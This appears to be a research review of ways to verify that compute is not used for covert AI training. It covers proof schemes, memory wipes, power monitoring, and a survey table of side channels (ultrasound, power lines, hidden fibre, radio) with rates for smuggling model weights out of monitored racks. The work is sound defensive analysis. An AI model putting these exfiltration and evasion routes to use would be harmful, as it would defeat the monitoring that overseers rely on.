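*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes checking that a workload is compartmentalised, a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. In a compartmentalised workload, the traffic divides into separate pairs of inputs and outputs. Each output must be computable from a small input and a frozen program, which includes the model's weights, using a limited amount of computation. This check may be enough to rule out large training runs.

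Ordinary answers easily meet this condition. Even a million-token prompt is only about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens, far fewer than leading models use, needs a million times as much data and computation as a single answer of that length. One of the paper's authors therefore puts the gap between inference and any large training run at six or more orders of magnitude.

A prover might try to divide the training into small steps that each look like one answer. But each step must start from the weights that the previous step produced, and those aren't part of the frozen program. For a very large model, the weights and the other numbers training needs take up 10 to 20 terabytes, which is five to ten million times the size of the two-megabyte input. The paper argues that no training method, even one designed for the purpose, could close this gap for a frontier run.

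The argument is much weaker for small-scale training. An update of 784 bytes is thousands of times smaller than a two-megabyte input. The limit on computation may not help much either. With 100 billion active weights, processing a million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and one attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun takes about three times as many, assuming the chips run at full speed. A limit that allows very long prompts would therefore come close to allowing some useful experiments. This is not an error in the paper, which claims only to rule out frontier training.

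The proposal is also new, and it isn't yet clear whether it works against a determined prover. Companies may also stop separating training from inference. If future products update their weights as they serve users, inference itself will no longer be compartmentalised, and an agreement would have to ban those products or relax the rule.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an approved program produced a given output, and it reveals nothing else about the prover's program or data. It could give the verifier as much assurance as inspecting the program would, and neither side would need to trust the other's machines.

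The main obstacle is how long proofs take to compute. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proving a single token from a model the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds. Newer systems can prove more than one token per second, but only for small models.

Sampling helps here too, because the prover has to prove only the tokens the verifier picks. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computation as the original token, and the prover sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs. It can then prove one token in a billion. On average, about a billion bad tokens would get through before the verifier caught one, and they could hide about two gigabytes of data. That would be tolerable if the aim were only to protect a large model.

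Each token depends on all the text before it, and the proof has to cover that dependence too. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the computation needed may rise by another factor of 10,000. The prover could then prove only one token in ten trillion, and about 21 terabytes, enough for several copies of the largest models, could get out before the leak was detected. Proofs would have to take thousands of times less computation before sampling could make them practical for long conversations.

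Another difficulty is that many proof systems replace the chips' arithmetic with a simpler, less precise kind, so the proof may not match what the chip did. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* presents a system that handles standard high-precision arithmetic directly. A proof system can also contain mistakes that let a prover get a false claim accepted without anyone noticing.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose a system that checks the chips' real arithmetic, and estimate that a usable prototype would take about 36 months to build and would slow training by less than 10%. They also list 13 unsolved problems. Their design is meant to prove that a declared training run followed its rules, so it would be most useful after an inference-only stage, when the parties allow training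 again.

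## Physical channels that bypass the monitored cables

Recomputation and bandwidth caps only affect data that passes through the monitored cables. A prover could also try to send data out by radio, sound or the power supply, or have someone carry it out. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed works only if the cluster has no other link to the outside, but they treat that isolation as a separate problem. The design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also depends on this isolation.

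In May 2026, MIRI published a survey of these physical channels and proposed a defence that would limit leakage through them to single-digit kilobits per second.

### Published rates for each medium

Some channels need only a computer's ordinary parts, controlled by software. Others need a transmitter that the prover has hidden in the racks, which inspectors could find. An ultrasonic transmitter, for example, has no legitimate use in an AI server.

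The table gives the rates in MIRI's survey and the time each would take to move a terabyte of weights.

| Medium | Hidden transmitter? | Rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips, point-blank | no | 300 kb/s | 10 months |
| Radio from memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | no | 100 kb/s | 2.5 years |
| Power line, using software alone | no | 1 kb/s | 254 years |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, at 1.5 m | no | 40 b/s | 6,300 years |
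| Ultrasound in air, at 0.7 m | yes | 800 kb/s | 4 months |
| Ultrasound in air, at 6 m | yes | 180 kb/s | 1.4 years |
| Sound through 6 cm of steel | yes | 17 Mb/s | 5 days |
| Sound through steel, water and steel | yes | 4 Mb/s | 23 days |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | yes | hundreds of kb/s (estimate) | months |
| Power line, using a modem | yes | several Mb/s | weeks |
| Vibrations picked up by optical fibre | yes | over 1 Mb/s (estimate) | up to 3 months |

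Most of these figures come from laboratory tests over short distances, and real data centres could be better or worse for the sender. The radio tests used desktop computers with an older type of memory, and the signal reached only about three metres when the computer had an ordinary metal case. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions. The hardware is hard for independent researchers to study because its designs are secret.

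The data rates reported for sound depend heavily on the path. One team sent 17 megabits per second through a single block of steel, while another sent 19 kilobits per second through two steel plates with fluid between them. The teams used different equipment, but the difference suggests that breaks in the material help the defender. There is little evidence about cooling water. The four-megabit test sent sound across layers of steel and water rather than along a pipe, and the electrical figure is an unverified calculation.

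An undeclared optical fibre would be far faster than anything in the table. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of an ordinary data-centre link, it could carry a terabyte in 20 seconds. Fibre is less than a millimetre thick and easy to conceal. Metal walls and jammers don't affect the light inside it, so inspectors have to find the fibre itself.

MIRI leaves magnetic fields, heat, radioactivity and gravitational waves out of its defence because their low frequencies limit how much data they can carry. This makes sense for model weights but not for experimental results, since a 250-byte training recipe takes 50 seconds to send at 40 bits per second.

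People can also carry data on storage devices. Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties jointly monitor the entrances, fences and cameras of data centres, and cite the continuous monitoring provisions of START, a nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent. They think this would be highly feasible within two years. But this monitoring is meant to stop people from removing AI chips, and a memory card is much easier to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that guards loyal to the prover check staff for storage devices as they leave a facility that analyses the prover's data. To stop the prover's own staff from carrying out results, the verifier would need guards it trusts.

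### Weaker signals and louder noise

Shields and filters weaken a covert signal, while jammers drown it in noise. Sensors limit how strongly the prover dares to transmit in the first place. Let *P* be the strongest signal the prover can send without being noticed, *a* the fraction that gets through the shielding, and *J* the power of the jamming noise at the receiver. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, the capacity over a bandwidth *B* is then

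*C* ≤ *B* log₂(1 + *Pa*/*J*).

Suppose the verifier wants to hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second. This requires

log₂(1 + *Pa*/*J*) = 1,000 / 10⁹ = 10⁻⁶,

so *Pa*/*J* has to be about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers measure such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Here the result is −62 dB, meaning that the signal has to be 62 dB weaker than the noise.

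At this level, every tenfold cut in capacity takes another 10 dB. Limiting capacity to five kilobits per second takes about 55 dB, and limiting it to one bit per second takes 92 dB. No finite amount of shielding and jamming brings the capacity to zero.

A jammer could also hide the covert signal from the verifier's own sensors. MIRI suggests two ways to avoid this. The jammer can pause briefly, at times the prover can't predict, so that the sensors can check for signals. Or the sensors can subtract the noise, since the verifier generated it and knows its pattern. Ordinary radios have reduced their own jamming noise by 39 dB in this way, a factor of about 8,000. If the prover transmits no more loudly than the remaining noise to avoid detection, its signal is already 39 dB below the jamming. Shielding then has to provide only the other 23 dB, a factor of 200.

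Adding the two figures works for a receiver in a neighbouring rack, with a metal sheet between the racks and a jammer aimed at the receiver. It does not work for a receiver outside the enclosure, because MIRI's example design puts the jammers inside, so the enclosure weakens the noise along with the signal. Jamming and shielding each still set a limit there, but only the stricter limit applies.

Shielding alone might be enough against radio. According to MIRI, tests suggest that some existing secure enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB. That would take a signal from 38 dB above the background noise to 62 dB below it. But AI racks need a lot of air, power and cabling, and every opening makes 100 dB harder to reach.

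### A defence for one pod

MIRI's example is a pod of eight racks, each with 72 chips, inside an enclosure of thin sheet metal. In theory, a millimetre of steel absorbs more than 1,200 dB at the frequency used in the radio tests, so nearly all the leakage would come through doors, vents and cable openings. The design therefore routes cables, water and air through passages with at least two right-angled bends. Metal sheets separate the racks, which have jammers and sensors pointed at them.

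The enclosure also blocks most airborne sound. Gaps between the racks and soft mounts under them keep vibrations from spreading through solid material. The cooling water falls through open air inside a tank, which breaks the path for sound and, with grounding, for electrical signals. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anyone drills into it from a tunnel below.

The monitored fibres could carry hidden optical signals, such as extra wavelengths that the verifier's equipment doesn't record. A device controlled by the verifier can remove these signals by converting the light into an electrical signal and generating new light from it. An inference pod needs a handful of these converters, at a few hundred dollars each. A pod used for training would need hundreds of faster ones, which could together cost several percent of the servers' price.

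Power cables are harder to protect because a filter has to let the power through. Commercial filters that meet strict security standards usually pass frequencies up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that this leaves each cable with a capacity of 10 to 67 kilobits per second, depending on the noise. A pod has 64 cables, so together they could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second, at least a hundred times the target.

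MIRI expects that adding noise to the cables and listening for hidden signals would cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kilobits per second, which is most of a five-kilobit allowance for the pod, before counting any other channel.

If governments had to act quickly, MIRI would first defend against radio emissions from standard parts and signals in power lines, because the prover can use both without hiding a device. The other defences could follow as manufacturers produced more equipment.

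### Parts, guards and destroyed racks

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per pod. At $4 million per rack, this is about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The raw sheet metal costs less than $450. Power filters probably cost the most, but manufacturers now build them to order and mostly by hand, so the price of mass-produced ones is uncertain.

In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya, who also wrote the survey, expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The parts easily meet this standard. But the estimate leaves out guards, inspections, downtime and any hardware inspectors destroy. Together, these could cost more than the parts.

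A cluster of 1,000 racks has 125 pods, so the parts would cost between about $4 million and $19 million. If inspectors took ten racks apart to look for hidden devices, they could destroy up to $40 million of hardware in a single round. If 1% of the racks contained a hidden device and a teardown always found it, ten teardowns would have only a 9.6% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would take about 300 teardowns, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion.

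Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on cheaper methods. They could test an enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much signal escapes, which might be practical for most pods. They could open some servers and compare X-rays of components with those of a trusted example. They could also limit destructive inspection to parts that are cheap to replace and offer good hiding places.

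All these calculations assume that an inspector who examines a modified part will notice the modification. MIRI is not sure that even a complete teardown favours the inspector over a state that has altered the hardware during manufacture. MIRI's intuition is that a capable intelligence agency with unlimited time would be hard to fool, and that the prover could never be sure what the agency would miss. To preserve that uncertainty, MIRI suggests that the verifier keep the full sensitivity of its sensors secret.

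### How well tested the defence is

The survey is based on three weeks of reading, and nobody has yet built the defence it describes or tried to attack it. The physics is the best-supported part, because Shannon–Hartley gives an upper limit on data rate that real transmitters never quite reach, and steel and air gaps block signals in well-understood ways. It is less certain that the list of channels is complete. MIRI believes it is, but admits that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for missing channels.

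Cankaya's working paper repeats the main conclusions but lists several remaining tasks. Engineers have not demonstrated combining jamming and listening in hardware for this purpose, although Cankaya thinks this would be easy with ordinary electronics. Power filters and enclosures need designs that factories can produce quickly in large numbers. Nobody has tried to run undeclared work on protected machines and get the results out.

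Other assessments also suggest that this work is at an early stage. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for depending on systems that don't exist yet, and notes that the plan's own assessment lists side-channel protection as either not started or not on track.

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what could become one of the first relevant tests. Over 18 months, an independent team will attack monitoring equipment on two servers with eight chips each, including through side channels and physical tampering. The project will publish the results even if the equipment fails. But its acceptance targets don't include a maximum rate for side channels, which Lucid expects to limit and measure, not eliminate. A test on two servers also can't show how well an enclosure would work around a pod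 of 576 chips.

### One limit per pod or one for the building

MIRI sets its target for each rack or pod, while Cankaya's working paper leaves the size of the monitored unit to negotiation. This choice matters because leaks from separate pods add up. A cluster of 200,000 chips has about 350 pods of this size. If each pod leaked five kilobits per second, together they could leak a terabyte in about 53 days, compared with about 51 years if the same limit covered the whole building.

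The verifier could not easily reach the stricter total by tightening the limit on each pod. Every pod would have to stay below about 14 bits per second, which means weakening each channel by another 25 dB or so. The 64 power cables would have to average no more than 0.2 bits per second each, far below the tens of bits that MIRI hopes for.

A second boundary around the building is more promising. Many of these signals fade within a few metres, so guards and fences already help by keeping receivers away. But power lines, water pipes and staff also cross this boundary, and Baker and colleagues note that blocking radio waves may require a large metal cage.

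With a boundary only around the building, pods could still communicate with each other. A hidden channel running at the 17 megabits per second achieved through steel would carry about two megabytes per second, twice the tightest cap that suits a busy text-only rack. It could send the 27-gigabyte compressed update from the earlier training example in about three and a half hours, compared with 500 days at five kilobits per second. A verifier therefore needs the pod limit to keep pods from training together and the building limit to keep large models from leaving.

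Neither limit prevents short findings from getting through. Even at 14 bits per second, a 250-byte training recipe takes only a little over two minutes to send, although Cankaya and colleagues argue that practically all meaningful results are far too large for very slow channels.

The prover needs even stricter protection for the secure facility where the verifier's machines check its records. Cankaya warns that a leak of just a few bits could matter there. The facility may need only three racks, so the prover can guard it much more heavily than a whole data centre.

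## Memory wipes and checks on spare capacity

Caps and shielding limit how fast data can enter or leave a rack, but undeclared data can still build up inside it for weeks. In a memory wipe, the prover overwrites everything a machine has stored and proves to the verifier that nothing undeclared survived. The machine then reloads approved software and weights, so a hidden training run on it loses its progress. Between wipes, the chips can still do hidden work. Researchers therefore also propose checking that declared work takes up nearly all of a machine's memory or computing time.

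### What a wipe adds to a bandwidth cap

Right after a complete wipe, a rack holds no undeclared data. Anything it later holds from outside must have come in through the capped connection, so

undeclared data brought in ≤ bandwidth cap × time since the last wipe.

A cap of ten megabytes per second and a daily wipe would limit transfers to 864 gigabytes between wipes. That is slightly less than the size of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, but such a model might compress to about 144 gigabytes and fit easily. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second and 43 minutes between wipes, the limit falls to about 260 megabytes. That is enough for two mid-sized adapters or about 120 million tokens of text, and one NanoGPT speedrun record needed six times that many tokens.

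In a busy rack the real amount would be lower, because legitimate prompts use the same allowance. Physical channels add only 54 megabytes a day at five kilobits per second.

The limit does not cover data that the rack computes itself. An approved model is already in memory, and training can change all its weights without sending anything across the perimeter. Only the rack's speed and the time between wipes restrict this training. In 43 minutes, a modern rack performs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the amount used in the original experiments behind five standard training techniques. A wipe also cannot erase results that have already left.

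A longer run would have to send its progress out under the cap before each wipe and bring it back in afterwards. In the 43-minute case, new weights for a trillion-weight model are far too large to move this way, but the smallest reinforcement learning updates, at a few hundred bytes, are small enough. Wipes therefore add the most protection against long runs that heavily change a large model, and the least against short experiments.

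### How a machine can prove that it has erased its memory

A verifier can leave no room for hidden data in a machine's memory by filling it completely with the verifier's own data. The verifier cannot rely on the machine's report that its memory is empty, because the prover controls the software that produces the report. Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software protocol based on this idea in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). Researchers developed these protocols, called proofs of secure erasure, mainly for cheap internet-connected devices that might carry malware.

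A typical protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, called a seed. The machine uses it to compute a very large amount of random-looking data, which fills its memory.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations.
3. The machine has to answer each question within a strict time limit.
4. The verifier computes the correct answers from the same seed and compares them.

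The time limit stops the machine from throwing the data away and regenerating pieces on request. For this to work, regenerating a piece has to be slow. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, achieve this by making each piece of data, called a label, depend on earlier ones:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*pₖ*))

*H* is a hash function with unpredictable outputs, and *p*₁ to *pₖ* are the earlier labels that label *n* depends on. To recompute a discarded label, a machine must first recover the labels used to compute it, and the ones those depend on in turn. Some labels, such as those near the start, would still be easy to recompute, so the machine uses these only as intermediate steps and leaves them out of the fill.

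Let *γ* be the smallest number of hashes needed to recompute a missing label, and *q* the number a cheater can compute within the time limit. The protocol is secure against recomputation if *q* < *γ*.

The prover might also fetch the answer from another machine. Most earlier protocols ruled this out by assuming that the device was completely cut off during the wipe. Bursuc and colleagues need only assume that any accomplice is too far away to answer in time. They proved that their method erases all but a small part of the memory, whereas one earlier proof covered only 1/32 of it.

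In a data centre, the accomplice could be the next machine in the same rack. Cankaya estimates that a machine takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast network. A timer close to the machine should be able to distinguish the two, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a data-centre network. The verifier could instead disconnect the machines from each other.

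The prover also has to fill all the memory at the same time. If it filled one disk and then the next, hidden data could move from the second disk to the first between the two fills. The same applies to machines that share fast links, and to the memory inside network switches. The verifier could wipe two racks at different times if a bandwidth cap separates them, because any data that moves between them counts as incoming data under the cap.

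A fairly small number of random questions is enough to detect missing memory. If 0.01% of the memory is missing, 30,000 questions have a 95% chance of hitting a missing part. At one millisecond each, they take 30 seconds.

### Amodo Design's tests

Amodo Design tried this method in 2026, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The company first used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer with two gigabytes of memory. The wipe was slow, but it overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of that memory and all of an attached disk. The company then measured how fast an AI server with an NVIDIA H200 chip and a 32-core AMD processor could produce the fill data.

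Most of the work is computing labels that the machine does not keep. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. To produce that many hard-to-recompute labels from a single graph, the machine has to compute about 9.1 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. At 40.9 million hashes per second, this would take about 61 hours.

Amodo reduced the time by splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph. Smaller graphs need fewer intermediate labels, and different processor cores can work on different chunks. But if the chunks are too small, a cheater could recompute a missing label before the deadline. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes, and chose graphs where recomputing a missing label takes at least 65,536.

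The margin is only a factor of 1.6, so a prover that could hash somewhat faster might eliminate it. But an honest machine should need much less than a millisecond, and a stricter limit would widen the margin.

Amodo then scaled the results up to a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. Each GB200 rack has 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, divided among 18 trays. Amodo estimates that wiping everything in a tray except the disks would take about 43 minutes. Since each tray can compute its own fill, a whole rack should take about as long. Nobody has yet tested this on a GB200.

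The 43-minute figure comes from a corrected version of the analysis. Amodo's first results left out the part of the security requirement that has the machine keep only labels that are hard to recompute. Without it, a cheater could discard the labels that are easy to recompute, use the space for something else and regenerate them when asked.

Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes because only a small part of it works as a fast cache. It averaged 160 mebibytes (about 168 megabytes) per second over the whole drive and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might shorten this. If the storage were split equally across eight drives, for example, filling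 it would take about three hours.

### What stays unwiped

The machine cannot overwrite the software that performs the wipe, so the memory holding that software stays unwiped. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than one gibibyte with a minimal operating system, although it does not yet know how much space the AI chips' own software needs. The table compares a gibibyte with the items a prover might want to keep.

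| Item | Size | How many fit in 1 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 TB | none |
| Qwen2-1.5B, heavily compressed | 220 MB | 4 |
| Mid-sized adapter | 100 MB | 10 |
| Table of 10,000 training runs | 200 KB | 5,400 |
| Code change of 15 lines | 1 KB | 1 million |
| TinyLoRA update, 392 numbers | 784 bytes | 1.4 million |

A wipe this thorough would destroy a large hidden model, but almost any research result could survive it. If the gibibyte left unwiped is per tray, a rack could keep about 19 gigabytes, enough for several small models.

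*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a stricter standard. Clymer wants to be sure that a rack of 100 chips, with 192 gigabytes of memory each, is not hiding even a one-gigabyte model. That model would take up 0.005% of the memory, so the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99%. Clymer thinks this might be impractical, because the verifier may not know about all the memory in the prover's hardware, including memory that only the built-in software can reach. Such unknown memory seems a more serious problem than the operating system, whose size the verifier knows.

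### The cost of frequent wipes

A rack cannot serve users during a wipe. If each wipe takes 43 minutes, the share of time lost is

43 / (43 + minutes of service between wipes).

The table shows how the loss of service compares with the limit on incoming data.

| Service between wipes | Time lost | Limit at 100 KB/s | Limit at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 30 MB | 3 GB |
| 43 minutes | 50% | 260 MB | 26 GB |
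| 6 hours | 11% | 2.2 GB | 216 GB |
| 1 day | 3% | 8.6 GB | 864 GB |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 60 GB | 6 TB |

At the present speed, it is practical to wipe a rack daily, but not every few minutes as Clymer wanted. To wipe a rack after every five minutes of service and lose only a tenth of its time, the prover would have to finish each wipe in about 33 seconds, nearly 80 times faster than Amodo's estimate. If the disks are wiped too, even one wipe after each full day of service would take up half the rack's time.

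The obvious remedy is to keep disks out of the racks. Amodo plans to study data centres that keep storage separate from the trays, and partial wipes that cover a different part of the system each time. Storage outside the perimeter does not need wiping, because the bandwidth cap limits what the rack can read from it. Partial wipes are harder to justify, because data could be moved to a part that isn't being wiped unless the verifier can block movement between parts.

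The rack also has to reload its approved model. If Clymer's separate channel for approved models runs at 400 gigabits per second, loading a terabyte takes about 20 seconds, which adds little to a 43-minute wipe. Users would notice other effects, because the wipe deletes the stored intermediate results for every conversation in progress and the rack has to process those conversations again from the beginning.

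### Whether declared work fills the machine

Memory wipes limit what a rack can accumulate, but a half-idle rack can still do a lot of hidden work between wipes. A short 2025 post, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, discusses whether owners could use cryptography to prove that a chip is doing very little besides an allowed computation.

One approach is proof of memory. The verifier can rerun a sample of the declared work to measure how much memory it needs, and can test directly whether the declared data is in memory. In Cankaya's design, the machine must answer a question about part of the approved model within a time limit, which shows that the model is in its memory and not on a disk or another server.

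Declared work rarely fills the memory. A rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory needs only about one terabyte for a copy of a trillion-weight model. Conversations in progress may take up much of the rest, but their share varies with demand, so the prover would have to fill the remainder with random data and keep answering questions about it.

If the verifier accounts for 95% of the fast memory, 675 gigabytes remain unaccounted for. At eight bytes per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 84 billion weights. Accounting for 99.9% would leave enough for about 1.7 billion weights, still far more than the speedrun's 124 million. Proof of memory could therefore stop a rack from training a very large model in secret, but many useful experiments would fit in the remaining memory.

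Proof of work applies the same reasoning to computation. Cankaya expects recomputation to help here, because it can reveal details such as the batch size, which the verifier can use to work out how busy the chips were.

Demand varies, however, so even chips that do no hidden training are often idle. The verifier could give them puzzles to compute during that time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds. In one, the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a given value, which it can do only by trying many inputs. Others require large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI work, or a long chain of calculations that the chip cannot do in parallel. A slow answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else. Another test checks whether data is in the chip's own memory, since reading it from elsewhere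 takes longer.

Search puzzles are a noisy measure of computing power because the time needed to solve one depends on luck. The standard deviation of the solving time is about equal to its average, so after *n* puzzles the average has a relative error of 1/√*n*. Detecting a 5% shortfall in computing power at two standard errors takes about 1,600 puzzles, and detecting a 0.1% shortfall takes four million. Matrix multiplications take a more predictable time and use less power. Puzzles consume electricity without producing anything useful. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

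### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well a power meter on the supply cable would detect hidden computation and found that a meter alone is a weak check. The idea behind the check is that every operation uses energy, so the total could reveal hidden computation, and the meter does not depend on the prover's chips or software.

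The energy used per operation varies widely. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within the common 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data. A verifier who knows only the total energy used has to accept any figure that honest work could have produced, so hidden work can use up the difference between what the honest work used and the highest acceptable figure.

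Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, and *β* the most hidden work that could go unnoticed, also as a share of that capacity. With the measured values for the A100,

*β* = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*).

The first expression is based on energy. More declared work creates more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle energy use. The second is based on time, since hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor of two allows for hidden work that uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

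The two expressions are equal at *h* = 0.42, where *β* is 1.16, so in the worst case the meter could miss more hidden operations than the chip's entire declared capacity. This upper limit assumes that everything favours the prover at once. In a test, the researchers hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity in a run that used the same total energy as an honest one.

The verifier can lower the limit with further information and assumptions, each added to the ones before:

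| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured AI workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was active throughout, not starting cold | 5.9% |

The drop to 34% depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet measure reliably. Without that measurement, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 100%. The two lowest figures also depend on an assumption about what the prover is doing, and the verifier cannot check that assumption with the meter.

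Even the lowest figure is slightly above Clymer's threshold of 5%, and it is about 60 times too high if only 0.1% of the world's computing power is undeclared. Kimpson and colleagues tested only one model of chip, one chip at a time, and used its built-in meter instead of an external one. An external meter would also measure cooling and power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty.

The pattern of the current may be more informative than the total. In a follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried to identify what kind of work a chip was doing rather than how much. A sensor clamped to the supply of an H200 took about 200,000 readings per second. A program learned the patterns of permitted work from earlier recordings and raised an alarm when the current no longer matched them. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared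 inference, typically within three seconds, although the recordings it learned from included no training.

The method depends on the prover not secretly training while the verifier makes the recordings. Otherwise, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. The experiment used a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and did not include a prover who adapts to the detector. Rollouts are ordinary inference, so the results give no reason to expect the detector to catch a cluster that generates them for training elsewhere.

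The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. Monitoring a random sample of 1,000 chips would still produce more than 100 an hour, and the two sides would have to investigate each alarm or get used to ignoring them.
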